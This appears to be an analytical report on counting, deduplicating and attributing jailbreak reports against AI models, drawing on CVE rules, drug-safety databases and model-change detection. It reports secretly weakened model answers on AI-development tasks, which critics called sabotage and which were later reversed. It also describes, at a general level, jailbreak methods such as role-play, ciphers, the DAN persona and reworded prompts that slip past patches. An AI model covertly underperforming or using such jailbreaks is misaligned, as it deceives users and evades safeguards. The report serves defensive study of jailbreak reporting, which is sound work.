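Anthropic's results show how misleading the simple bound can be. Participants sent 569,000 queries to an earlier version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, so the same formula would put the success rate below 1 in 190,000. But expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

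Hours of work are a better measure, because a bounty mainly tests how much effort an attack takes. If discoveries came at a constant rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would still be consistent with an average of one every 580 hours. That is about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person, which a determined group could easily put in.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the rate of serious attacks, meaning those that succeeded on more than five questions, fell from 0.019 per thousand queries on their oldest system to 0.005 on the newest. These rates are based on 13 serious attacks on the oldest system and one on the newest. Even if the two systems were equally weak and every query were independent, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 attacks would be on the newest system. The researchers also changed half the questions, the rewards and the underlying model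 between the two tests. The newest system may well be stronger, but this comparison doesn't show that it is.

The prize rules matter too. OpenAI's 2025 biology campaign reserved its top prize for a single prompt that got answers to all ten questions, so someone who got nine dangerous answers would not have won it. Before Fable 5's launch, a private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks, but SC Media reports that other outside testers found a few. One of those testers, Trajectory Labs, spent five days getting Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite Fable's safeguards.

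New attack methods can also quickly make a result outdated. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated method that improves a jailbreak by using only the target system's responses. In April, its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. That finding concerns a different company's system, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result.

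### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by tampering with a model's weights or losing control of it. One category requires no injury, but it concerns a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so a person tricking a model would not qualify.

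New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also covered critical failures of technical controls, if they provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for weapons advice might have met that test. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's narrower approach.

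Article 73 of the EU AI Act normally gives providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, 15 days to report a serious incident. They have less time for a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident counts as serious only if it led to one of the harms listed in the Act. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a jailbreak that made a recruitment system discriminate could count even if nobody was physically hurt. General-purpose chatbots more often fall under Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

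These laws would therefore usually not require anyone to report a jailbreak that was demonstrated in a test but never used to cause harm. Such a jailbreak may not enter a public catalogue either. OpenAI can issue CVE identifiers for its own products, but its policy for doing so excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly about "significant" jailbreaks, but the company decides which are significant.

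## When two reports describe the same failure

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company because recipients, as Longpre and colleagues found, don't normally pass reports on. The finder may also write to CERT/CC and post a screenshot, which other people repost. One discovery can therefore appear in a dozen places, and anyone counting reports must first decide which ones describe the same failure.

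Two reports can describe the same event, such as a single conversation that was emailed to the developer and posted on a forum as a screenshot. They can describe separate uses of the same technique, as when two strangers try the same role-play. They can also describe different techniques that exploit the same weakness. If a safety classifier works well only in plain English, for instance, one person might get past it with a cipher and another with a rarely used language.

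The six companies that officials counted in the Fable 5 dispute could therefore have been reporting one event, if five were passing on Amazon's finding. If each had tried Amazon's rewording for itself, there would have been six events but only one technique. Six separate techniques would have been much worse, because blocking Amazon's would have left five others.

Each of the four positions requires a different count. Statistical comparisons require the number of events, because the ratios used in drug safety assume that each report describes a separate event. Testers count techniques, because techniques are what they can repeat. A catalogue modelled on CVE counts weaknesses, because each identifier refers to something that needs fixing. Developers can see events in their logs, but they mainly want to know how many repairs to make, which may be fewer than the number of weaknesses because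 retraining one classifier may address several.

### How CVE decides what counts as one

Two flaws get separate CVE identifiers if the software maker could fix one without fixing the other. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed this test to replace an older one based on the type of vulnerability.

Under the CVE Program's current rules, a numbering authority that can't tell whether two problems are independently fixable should assign one identifier. Two errors that cause trouble only in combination also get one identifier. Products share an identifier if they contain the same vulnerable code, and get separate ones if they don't or if the authority isn't sure.

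The rules also distinguish a vulnerability, which is one instance in a particular product, from the kind of mistake behind it. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), names these kinds of mistakes. For example, two vulnerabilities with identifiers from 2004 and 2020 both belong to CWE-328, the class for outdated methods of fingerprinting data. They have separate identifiers because fixing one product doesn't fix the other.

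"Role-play gets past the safeguards" also describes a class of weakness. A catalogue entry has to be more specific, such as "role-play got past this product's classifier between these two dates."

### Where the rule strains

A software patch usually changes a few known lines of code, but retraining a model can change its answers to thousands of unrelated requests. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested prompts from 11 groups of jailbreaks on successive versions of ChatGPT. On the version OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The prompts relied on different tricks, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI had fixed one vulnerability or many.

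When the researchers then changed 1% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 52%. Changing 10% raised it to 86%. The update had apparently blocked the wording without removing the weakness. Taken literally, CVE's test would count a prompt and its lightly edited copy as two vulnerabilities, because OpenAI had blocked the original but not the copy.

The number of failures counted depends on how the developer fixes them. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, text-matching rules worked mainly on familiar attacks, while a retrained classifier also blocked variants. When a fix is incomplete, CVE lets a numbering authority treat the remaining problem as a new vulnerability or as part of the old one. A jailbreak catalogue should keep the old entry open, because otherwise a developer could improve its record by issuing many narrow patches and closing an entry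 for each.

It can also be unclear whether to record one failure or several when a technique works on several companies' models. Shen and colleagues' most effective prompts, written for ChatGPT, also succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% on Vicuna, an open model. These models don't share weights, so under CVE's shared-code rule each model would get its own identifier. But CERT/CC published a single note about a jailbreak that affected eight services, and 0DIN gives each disclosed jailbreak one entry with a count of the affected models. Counting by technique is sensible for warning developers, but it is a poor way to track repairs, because a fix by one company leaves the other companies' models exposed.

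Newer evidence also favours recording each model separately. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered jailbreaks and similar attacks from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X between January and May 2025. They tested 198 distinct attacks on nine commercial models and found that those that worked on one model often failed on another.

Two products from one company can need separate entries too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a weakness from that model's training could affect both, but a flaw in a classifier that only Fable 5 uses would not affect Mythos 5.

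### How drug-safety databases find duplicates

VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions, held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026. Many describe the same patient as another report. A doctor and a drug company may both report a case, or a follow-up may arrive without a link to the original. Published case studies are especially likely to be duplicated because many organisations screen the same journals and each submits its own report. Jailbreak reports are duplicated in a similar way when people repost a striking screenshot.

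Fixed rules are one way to find duplicates. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, a comparison of four databases, looked for reports that matched on every compared field or differed only by a missing element or a single character. But such rules give a match on paracetamol the same weight as a match on a rarely used drug.

vigiMatch, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used for over a decade to find duplicate reports, gives more weight to agreement on rare details. For each detail, it compares how probable a match is if the two reports describe the same case with how probable it is if they are unrelated. Suppose a share *f* of all reports mention a certain drug. Ignoring recording errors, the probability that both reports mention it is *f* if they describe the same case and *f*² if they are unrelated, so this match is 1/*f* times as likely for duplicates. That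 ratio is 10 for a drug mentioned in one report out of ten and 10,000 for a drug mentioned in one out of 10,000.

The original method adds the logarithms of these ratios to get a score. Disagreements lower the score, and missing details leave it unchanged. A mismatch on the reaction lowers it less than a mismatch on the drug, because people often code the same reaction differently.

*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, vigiMatch2025. It uses each country's reporting rates, extracts dates from the written descriptions, and learns from known duplicates how much weight to give each feature. A doctor checked 100 pairs that each version had flagged, and the researchers measured how many known duplicates each version found.

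| | 2017 version, drugs | 2025 version, drugs | 2025 version, vaccines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged pairs that were duplicates | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Known duplicates found, by test set | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

The new version is clearly better, but almost half of the pairs of drug reports it flagged weren't duplicates, so deleting one report from every flagged pair would discard good evidence.

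In one African country with 19,042 reports, the 2017 version flagged 42,933 pairs as suspected duplicates, and none of the 15 that the doctor checked was real. Deleting the suspected duplicates would have removed 30% of the country's reports. The 2017 version judged rarity by worldwide figures, so it could treat a shared drug as strong evidence of duplication even when that drug was in routine local use. The 2025 version flagged 409 pairs, and 6 of the 15 checked were real duplicates.

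When analysts compare two jailbreak posts, they should measure how rare a shared phrase is within the forum, because a phrase that is rare on the internet may appear in every post there. An identical prompt is weak evidence that two posts show the same event, because people copy prompts. An identical long answer is much stronger evidence, because a model will rarely write the same page twice unless someone has turned off the randomness in its word choice.

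Barrett and colleagues also warn that very similar reports can describe separate events. A vaccination campaign may produce many reports about people of the same age who received the same vaccine on the same day. A model launch can have the same effect when hundreds of people try one popular prompt that evening.

Exact copies are easier to find. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious add-ons for AI agents, compares files at three levels: identical content, identical text after minor tidying of spaces and line breaks, and similar structure. Exact matching removed 852 redundant records, and tidying the text led to only 23 more merges. The benchmark never treats similar structure as proof of the "same attack". Exact matching would work well for pasted text but miss a cropped screenshot, so analysts would first have to extract the words from the image.

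It would be better to prevent the confusion at the start by giving each case a unique number that stays the same whenever someone forwards it, as *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, a review of earlier research, recommends. A tool such as FLARE-AI could assign the number before it sends copies to several organisations. Someone would still have to check the matches, because when Barrett and colleagues tried linking reports by case number, an early check suggested that only about 76% of the links were right.

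### Grouping posts by technique

Shen and colleagues made an early attempt to group jailbreaks at scale. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Three people who checked 400 prompts agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

For every pair of jailbreaks, the researchers calculated how many single-character edits would turn one into the other. They linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5 and used a standard algorithm to find tightly connected groups. This produced 131 groups, over 90% of which had fewer than nine prompts.

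The method finds texts that derive from a common original. It is less good at identifying techniques, because a translation or thorough rewrite can use the same trick but share hardly any characters with the original. Four of the 11 largest groups had "dan" among their main keywords, after a well-known persona that supposedly ignores the rules. Someone counting techniques might well combine some of these groups.

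Comparing prompts by meaning instead of by characters would help with translations, but automatic grouping can still sort prompts by the wrong feature. *SoK* (2026) grouped templates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. In six of the ten groups, only one benchmark supplied at least 15% of the templates. Software that groups jailbreak posts could similarly sort them by each forum's house style.

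Broad categories have the opposite fault. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted dialogues from a contest into seven families of jailbreak, and 51% involved impersonation or a fictional scenario. A category that covers half the attacks is too broad to show that a particular trick has started to spread.

Many jailbreaks combine techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, government testers and published research. Nineteen relied on ciphers, and some of the 28 combined several techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assigns each attack to one category by its dominant mechanism and records the type of harm separately. Each attack is counted once, so the category totals add up to the number of attacks, but the categories don't show which combinations attackers use. Analysts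 could keep that information by recording every technique and marking one as dominant.

### Variants in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, groups reports by event, so a later article or lawsuit about the same event is added to the existing incident as another report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) lists more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports, about four reports per incident.

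Some AI systems cause the same harm repeatedly, and editors can't investigate every case from scratch. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) gave the example of a facial recognition system that keeps misidentifying people at checkpoints. They proposed treating each later case as a "variant" of the first incident if it involves the same system, the same causes and similar harm. Each variant gets its own number, added to the end of the incident's number, so people can still cite it.

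The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) advises editors to link two events as "related" rather than as variants if either system is unknown or the mechanisms differ substantially. Many jailbreak screenshots could therefore be linked only as "related", because they don't show which system produced the output. Uses of the same jailbreak on two companies' models wouldn't count as variants either, although 0DIN would give the jailbreak one entry.

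Variants are of limited use for most jailbreak reports because the database normally excludes security demonstrations that caused no harm from its incidents, though it can record the risk as an "issue". If criminals used the same jailbreak of the same model against two hospitals, the second attack could be a variant, but safe demonstrations of that jailbreak by a hundred researchers would not count as incidents.

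### A record with links instead of merges

Undoing a merge can be awkward in existing databases. CVE can split a merged entry, but it has to issue new identifiers. The AI Incident Database's tool for merging the names of companies and products has no ordinary way to reverse a merge, and Atherton and McGregor warn that similar names don't necessarily refer to the same entity.

A jailbreak database could avoid the problem by linking entries at three levels and never combining them:

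| Level | What an entry contains | What links it to others |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The original post, image or email, with its date, source and claimed system | "Repeats" an earlier report, or "uses" a technique |
| Technique | The type of method, with test results for each model | "Exploits" one or more weaknesses |
| Weakness | The part of a particular system that failed, and its class | Shares a class with weaknesses in other systems |

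Every link would carry a date, a reason and the name of whoever made it. If two reports turned out to describe separate failures, an editor would withdraw the "repeats" link and recalculate the totals. The original reports would still be intact, except where the law forbids keeping the material.

Outsiders could fill in most of the first two levels, but usually only the developer can establish the weakness. The developer could change one safeguard and rerun every technique the same number of times. Techniques whose success rates fell together might share a weakness. But a very broad filter could also stop unrelated techniques at once, so the developer should treat a shared drop as a clue and look for its cause.

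Identifying the technique and weakness behind each report takes more work than keeping a simple list, and NIST's backlog shows that schemes that depend on expert labour can fall behind. The database could accept every report immediately and leave those two fields blank until someone has time to investigate.

### What happens if every post counts

Suppose a developer collects 120 posts about jailbreaks of its model over four weeks. Reviewers find that 52 repeat an earlier post or screenshot. The other 68 are independent in the sense that each describes a separate use of the model, though many of the people may have learned the method from one another. These 68 reports involve five techniques. The most common technique appears in 34 reports, with weekly counts of 4, 18, 9 and 3.

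Counting all 120 posts would make the evidence look 76% larger than it is. The most common technique appears in 50% of the 68 independent reports, but its share of all 120 posts could range from 28% (34 posts), if none of the 52 repeats showed it, to 72% (86 posts), if all of them did. An error in either direction could create a false signal in a disproportionality test or hide a real one.

The extra posts would also make a wrong answer look precise. For 34 reports out of 68, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 38% to 62%. For 86 posts out of 120, it runs from 63% to 79%, which excludes the correct share of 50%.

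Counting repeats could change the weekly pattern even more. If all the repeats showed the most common technique and appeared in the second week, that week's count would rise from 18 to 70. Reports would seem to have increased more than seventeenfold since the first week, although independent reports increased only four-and-a-half-fold. Even that smaller increase could have causes other than more frequent failures, such as publicity.

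Removing too many posts would also be a mistake. If the developer had used software to find the 52 repeats and only 54% of its matches were right, as with vigiMatch2025's drug pairs, about 24 of the removed posts would describe separate events. The correct total would then be about 92 independent reports, and the developer could recover the missing 24 only if it had kept the original posts.

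## Which model version produced the output

Someone can know exactly how a jailbreak works without knowing which version of a product it worked on. Two people can try the same jailbreak on "Fable 5" a month apart and test different systems.

### What can change under one name

A developer can change a model by retraining its weights, editing its system prompt, or storing the weights less precisely to save money, which slightly alters the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025. Changes can also be accidental. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that year affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and nobody detected them for weeks.

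Tools and settings such as temperature also affect the output. Web search, for instance, gives the model new text to read. Developers may release a new version to a fraction of users first, so two people using the same product at the same time can get different versions.

Safety classifiers can change without any change to the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that caught almost every biology question, then released a retrained one in August 2026 without renaming the product. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the update to 6 August on the company's own apps and developer platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow.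 For a time, the old classifier could screen a biology jailbreak on one service while the new one screened the same jailbreak on another.

### When Opus answers for Fable

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But jailbreakers mostly ask the kinds of questions the classifiers look for, so they are much more likely than ordinary users to credit an answer to the wrong model.

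In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice when the switch happens and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user changes it back. Someone who misses the notice could keep attacking Opus and post the result as a jailbreak of Fable 5, and readers couldn't detect the error from a screenshot with the notice and label cropped out. Such an honest mistake could explain why Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of Pliny's outputs, but SecurityWeek didn't report which model Anthropic thought had produced them.

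The rules differ for programmers who use the API, the interface through which software calls the model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that they have to switch fallback on, and that a flagged request otherwise gets a refusal. With fallback on, each response names the model that answered, but software can easily record the wrong one when an answer arrives piece by piece. The first piece names Fable 5. If a classifier then stops Fable 5 partway through, Opus continues from the unfinished text, and a program that reads only the first name will credit the whole answer to Fable 5.

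After a fallback, the API also sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. It identifies the conversation by a fingerprint of its text, so if a tester sends an identical jailbreak fifty times, many of the later attempts may never reach Fable 5. The tester should switch fallback off or check which model each response names.

The fallback setting can change a result. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks in launch tests with fallback off, but performed about as well as Opus 4.8 with fallback on. Neither result measures what the underlying model can do without its safeguards.

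The fallback model has also changed. Anthropic's help page now lists Opus 5 for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. A report that states only "Fable 5 fell back" therefore doesn't identify the model that produced the output.

### The limits that had no label

Fable 5's restriction on helping people develop advanced language models was harder to detect because it did not involve switching to another model. *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording from the system card, Anthropic's 319-page safety document. Anthropic would weaken the answers through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". These methods respectively alter the text the model receives, adjust the model's internal activity as it writes, and use a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect fewer than 0.1% of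 organisations.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy but didn't tell users when it applied to them. A label naming the model would have been accurate but would not have shown that the policy was in effect, because Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answers. A researcher testing Fable 5 on such tasks could have recorded a low score without learning why.

Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. The company argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards avoided helping the developers most willing to break it.

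That is a reason to restrict the help, but a visible refusal would also have restricted it. Secrecy may make a limit harder to work around, but it also makes every outside test of the restricted subject unreliable, which is a serious drawback for a company that invites outsiders to check its models.

Anthropic soon relented, and its developer account announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week", as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the system card to match and listed the edits in a changelog. The announcement gave no exact time for the change, so some results from that week may be impossible to assign to either version. Testers should also save dated copies of a model's documentation, because the system card now has the new description of the safeguard in place of the old one.

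### What a report should record

Most reporting forms already ask for the model's name, but developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also needed the version, how the user reached the model, and the user's location, which can affect which laws apply. Claude, for example, has several modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, the API and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor.

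A useful report would contain at least these fields:

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time and time zone | Shows whether the output came before or after a known change |
| Access route | Apps, APIs and cloud services may have different safeguards |
| Model identifier returned with the answer | May differ from the model the user selected |
| Settings | Include temperature, reasoning mode, tools, any system prompt, and whether fallback was on |
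| Full transcript | Shows earlier turns and failed attempts, plus any files or search results the model read |
| Request identifier | Lets the developer find the exchange in its logs |

The transcript has to include files and search results because Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads. Text the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

The request identifier is the strongest evidence on the list, but it can be checked only while the matching logs exist. Anthropic deletes almost all Fable 5 traffic after 30 days, so a report that arrives six weeks after the output may be impossible to verify this way.

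The access route can matter even more than the version. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared some *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, with the official versions. One service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions, so a jailbreak of that service might reveal nothing about OpenAI's products.

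Few ordinary users could fill in the whole table. A developer should still accept their reports and mark the version as unknown, because guessing would be worse than leaving it blank.

### Detecting a silent change from outside

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to measure changes in a chatbot. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

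The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the tests had found a change in the model's behaviour but didn't establish that it had lost any ability. In the test of whether the model could identify primes, every number was prime. When they tried other numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was any good at the task. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running, but the code itself was no worse. Similarly, when a jailbreak stops working, the model may still give the forbidden information in response to different wording.

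Chen and his co-authors also compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. Three newer methods address the separate problem of detecting unannounced changes.

*Model Equality Testing* compares samples of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe the procedure:

1. The tester chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from a reference system, such as last month's version of the same service.
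2. The tester collects the same number of answers from the current system, with the same settings.
3. Software compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. It averages the matches within each sample and between the two samples.
4. The distance between the systems is the two within-sample averages added together, minus twice the between-sample average.
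5. The software shuffles the answers between the samples many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

Suppose pairs of answers match at 20% of positions within each sample but at only 14% between the two samples. The distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.12. It would be close to zero for identical systems.

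In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with compressed weights or hidden watermarks in their text. It could also detect retraining on computer code from answers to unrelated encyclopedia prompts, which suggests that retraining a model for one purpose often changes how it behaves on other tasks. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

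A passing result is weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that the test covers only the prompts in the sample, so it can't certify that a service is running the right model.

Some APIs can return, for each token (a word or piece of a word), the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it and to several alternatives. *Log probability tracking* compares these numbers over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process many users' requests together. The tester therefore repeats the request, averages the numbers for each possible token, and measures how far the averages have moved since the earlier sample. The tester then uses the same kind of shuffling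 to check whether the movement could be chance.

The method can detect a single step of retraining. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned these probabilities.

*Border input tracking*, from the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost exactly tied in probability. With the temperature at zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find such prompts, the tester sends many very short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends five of them 50 times each to record a reference mix of answers, and later sends each one three more times to check whether the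 mix has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues measured how well tests detect slight changes that they had made to open models. A test scores 0.5 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it separates altered from unaltered models perfectly.

| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
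| Log probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border input tracking | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a later experiment with more models, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. In that experiment, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its own paper because many of these alterations were much smaller.

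Both cheap methods found changes in commercial services. Log probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services in just over four months, but none on OpenAI's 19. The researchers had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so smaller changes could have gone unflagged. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details.

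Border input tracking found lasting changes on 8 of 53 services in 23 days. One matched a public changelog, which recorded that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. People who asked for the old model by its full name, including the version number, got the larger one.

Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that log probability tracking can't show what changed. A more serious problem for jailbreak reports is that both cheap tests can miss a change to a safety classifier. A classifier that reacts only to dangerous requests will ignore the letter "x", so a developer could replace it without affecting the result of either test. Both would probably have missed the retrained biology classifier for Fable 5.

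To catch such a change, a tester would have to send the same set of requests every day, some just inside the classifier's boundary and some just outside it. The tester could use Model Equality Testing to compare the answers, and *Real Money, Fake Models* has already used it with two sets of harmful requests. This would cost more than sending a single letter, and the tester would need the developer's permission to avoid having the account suspended.

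All these methods also need a sample from before the change. If nobody collected answers in early June, no statistical test can recover how Fable 5 behaved then.

### What a dated snapshot guarantees

Developers often offer snapshots, fixed versions of a model that can be called again later. A snapshot usually has a date in its name, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Developers promise that a snapshot's weights will stay the same, and the evidence suggests that they can keep that promise. Log probability tracking found no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025.

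The promise doesn't necessarily cover the classifiers, routing or hardware. Bugs like Anthropic's in 2025 can change a model's answers while its weights stay the same. Most people use chatbots through an app, where the developer chooses the version and adds a system prompt and tools. A jailbreak that works in the app may therefore fail on the matching snapshot, and that failure wouldn't show that the original report was false.

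A snapshot is still the best starting point for a repeat test because it removes one major source of change. But developers eventually retire old snapshots. For reports that could matter later, a developer should privately keep the old version, along with the classifiers and settings in use at the time. Only open models avoid this problem, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep an exact copy.

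### Batch numbers and the Eprex case

Drug regulators have a similar problem with biological medicines, which manufacturers make from living cells. Batches can differ slightly, and several companies may sell versions with the same generic name, so a side-effect report needs the brand and batch number to identify the product. *Traceability of Biopharmaceuticals in Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Vermeer, Straus and colleagues, 2013) found a batch number for fewer than a quarter of the biological medicines suspected of causing side effects in the main US and European databases.

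The Eprex case shows why such details matter. Eprex is a brand of epoetin, a drug that stimulates red blood cell production. Around 2000, some kidney patients who injected it under the skin developed antibodies that almost completely stopped their bodies from making red cells, causing a rare anaemia called pure red cell aplasia.

In 1998, the manufacturer of Eprex, a brand of epoetin, replaced one of the drug's stabilising ingredients, human albumin, with polysorbate 80 but kept the brand name. *Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy* (Bennett, Luminari and colleagues, 2004) estimated 18 cases of pure red-cell aplasia per 100,000 patient-years for the new formulation and 6 for the old one. The rates for two competing brands were 1 and 0.2. To see these differences, an analyst would have had to record both the brand and the formulation, because "epoetin" covered all the brands and "Eprex"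 covered both formulations.

Investigators still had trouble identifying the exact cause. One theory was that the new ingredient drew chemicals out of the syringes' rubber stoppers, and another was that poor storage had damaged the protein. The manufacturer and regulators responded with several measures, including coated stoppers, stricter handling and injection into a vein instead of under the skin. The rate fell by 83% worldwide, but because the measures overlapped, no one could tell from the fall alone how much each had helped.

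The nearest equivalent of a batch number for AI would be a code for the whole deployed system, which changes whenever the developer alters the weights, system prompt, classifiers or routing. The developer could show it beside every answer without revealing what had changed. Two reports with the same code would describe the same system, and outsiders would know when each change happened without having to detect it themselves.

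### Removing the jailbreak and putting it back

Doctors can judge whether a drug caused a patient's reaction by asking whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether it returned when the patient took the drug again.

Two common scales build on these questions. The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, sorts cases into categories such as "certain", "probable" and "possible". A "probable" case needs a reasonable response to stopping the drug, but the drug doesn't have to be restarted. The Naranjo scale has ten questions. It adds one point if the patient improved after stopping the drug, adds two if the reaction returned on restarting it, and subtracts one if the reaction didn't return. A total of nine or more counts as "definite".

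To check whether the jailbreak text caused the output, the tester sends the forbidden request without it, then restores the text and sends the request again. Doctors can rarely restart a suspect drug just to check whether it caused a reaction, because it might hurt the patient. A jailbreak tester can repeat the check hundreds of times, so the evidence about cause can be much stronger than in most drug reports.

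The tester should make many attempts with and without the jailbreak, in random order, and start a new conversation each time. If the developer changes the system partway through, the change will then affect both kinds of attempt about equally.

Another item on the Naranjo scale is whether the reaction appeared when the patient took a placebo. A tester can copy this by replacing the jailbreak with harmless text of the same length. If the harmless text works just as well, the model may be reacting to the length of the prompt rather than the supposed trick.

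### A test before and after day 15

In the invented example of the developer with 120 jailbreak posts, suppose the product changes on day 15 without an announcement. An outside tester happens to try the most common technique 50 times on day 10 and repeats the same test exactly on day 20. On both days, the tester also sends the request 50 times without the jailbreak.

| | Day 10 | Day 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
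| With the jailbreak | 18 of 50 (36%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| 95% Wilson interval | 24% to 50% | 2% to 16% |
| Without the jailbreak | 1 of 50 (2%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 95% Wilson interval | 0.4% to 10% | 0.4% to 10% |

On day 10, the jailbreak clearly made a difference. By day 20, its success rate had fallen by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 44 points. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such comparisons. The tester can conclude that the system responded differently to this test on the two days.

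The jailbreak may still work occasionally. Three successes with the jailbreak and one without it are too close to show whether it still has any effect. A true success rate of 10% would fit the day 20 result, and at that rate a persistent attacker would soon succeed.

The two tests also don't show when the change happened between them. Daily tests would narrow it down. Independent reports of this technique fell from 18 in the second week to 9 in the third, which fits a change on day 15, but people might also have lost interest.

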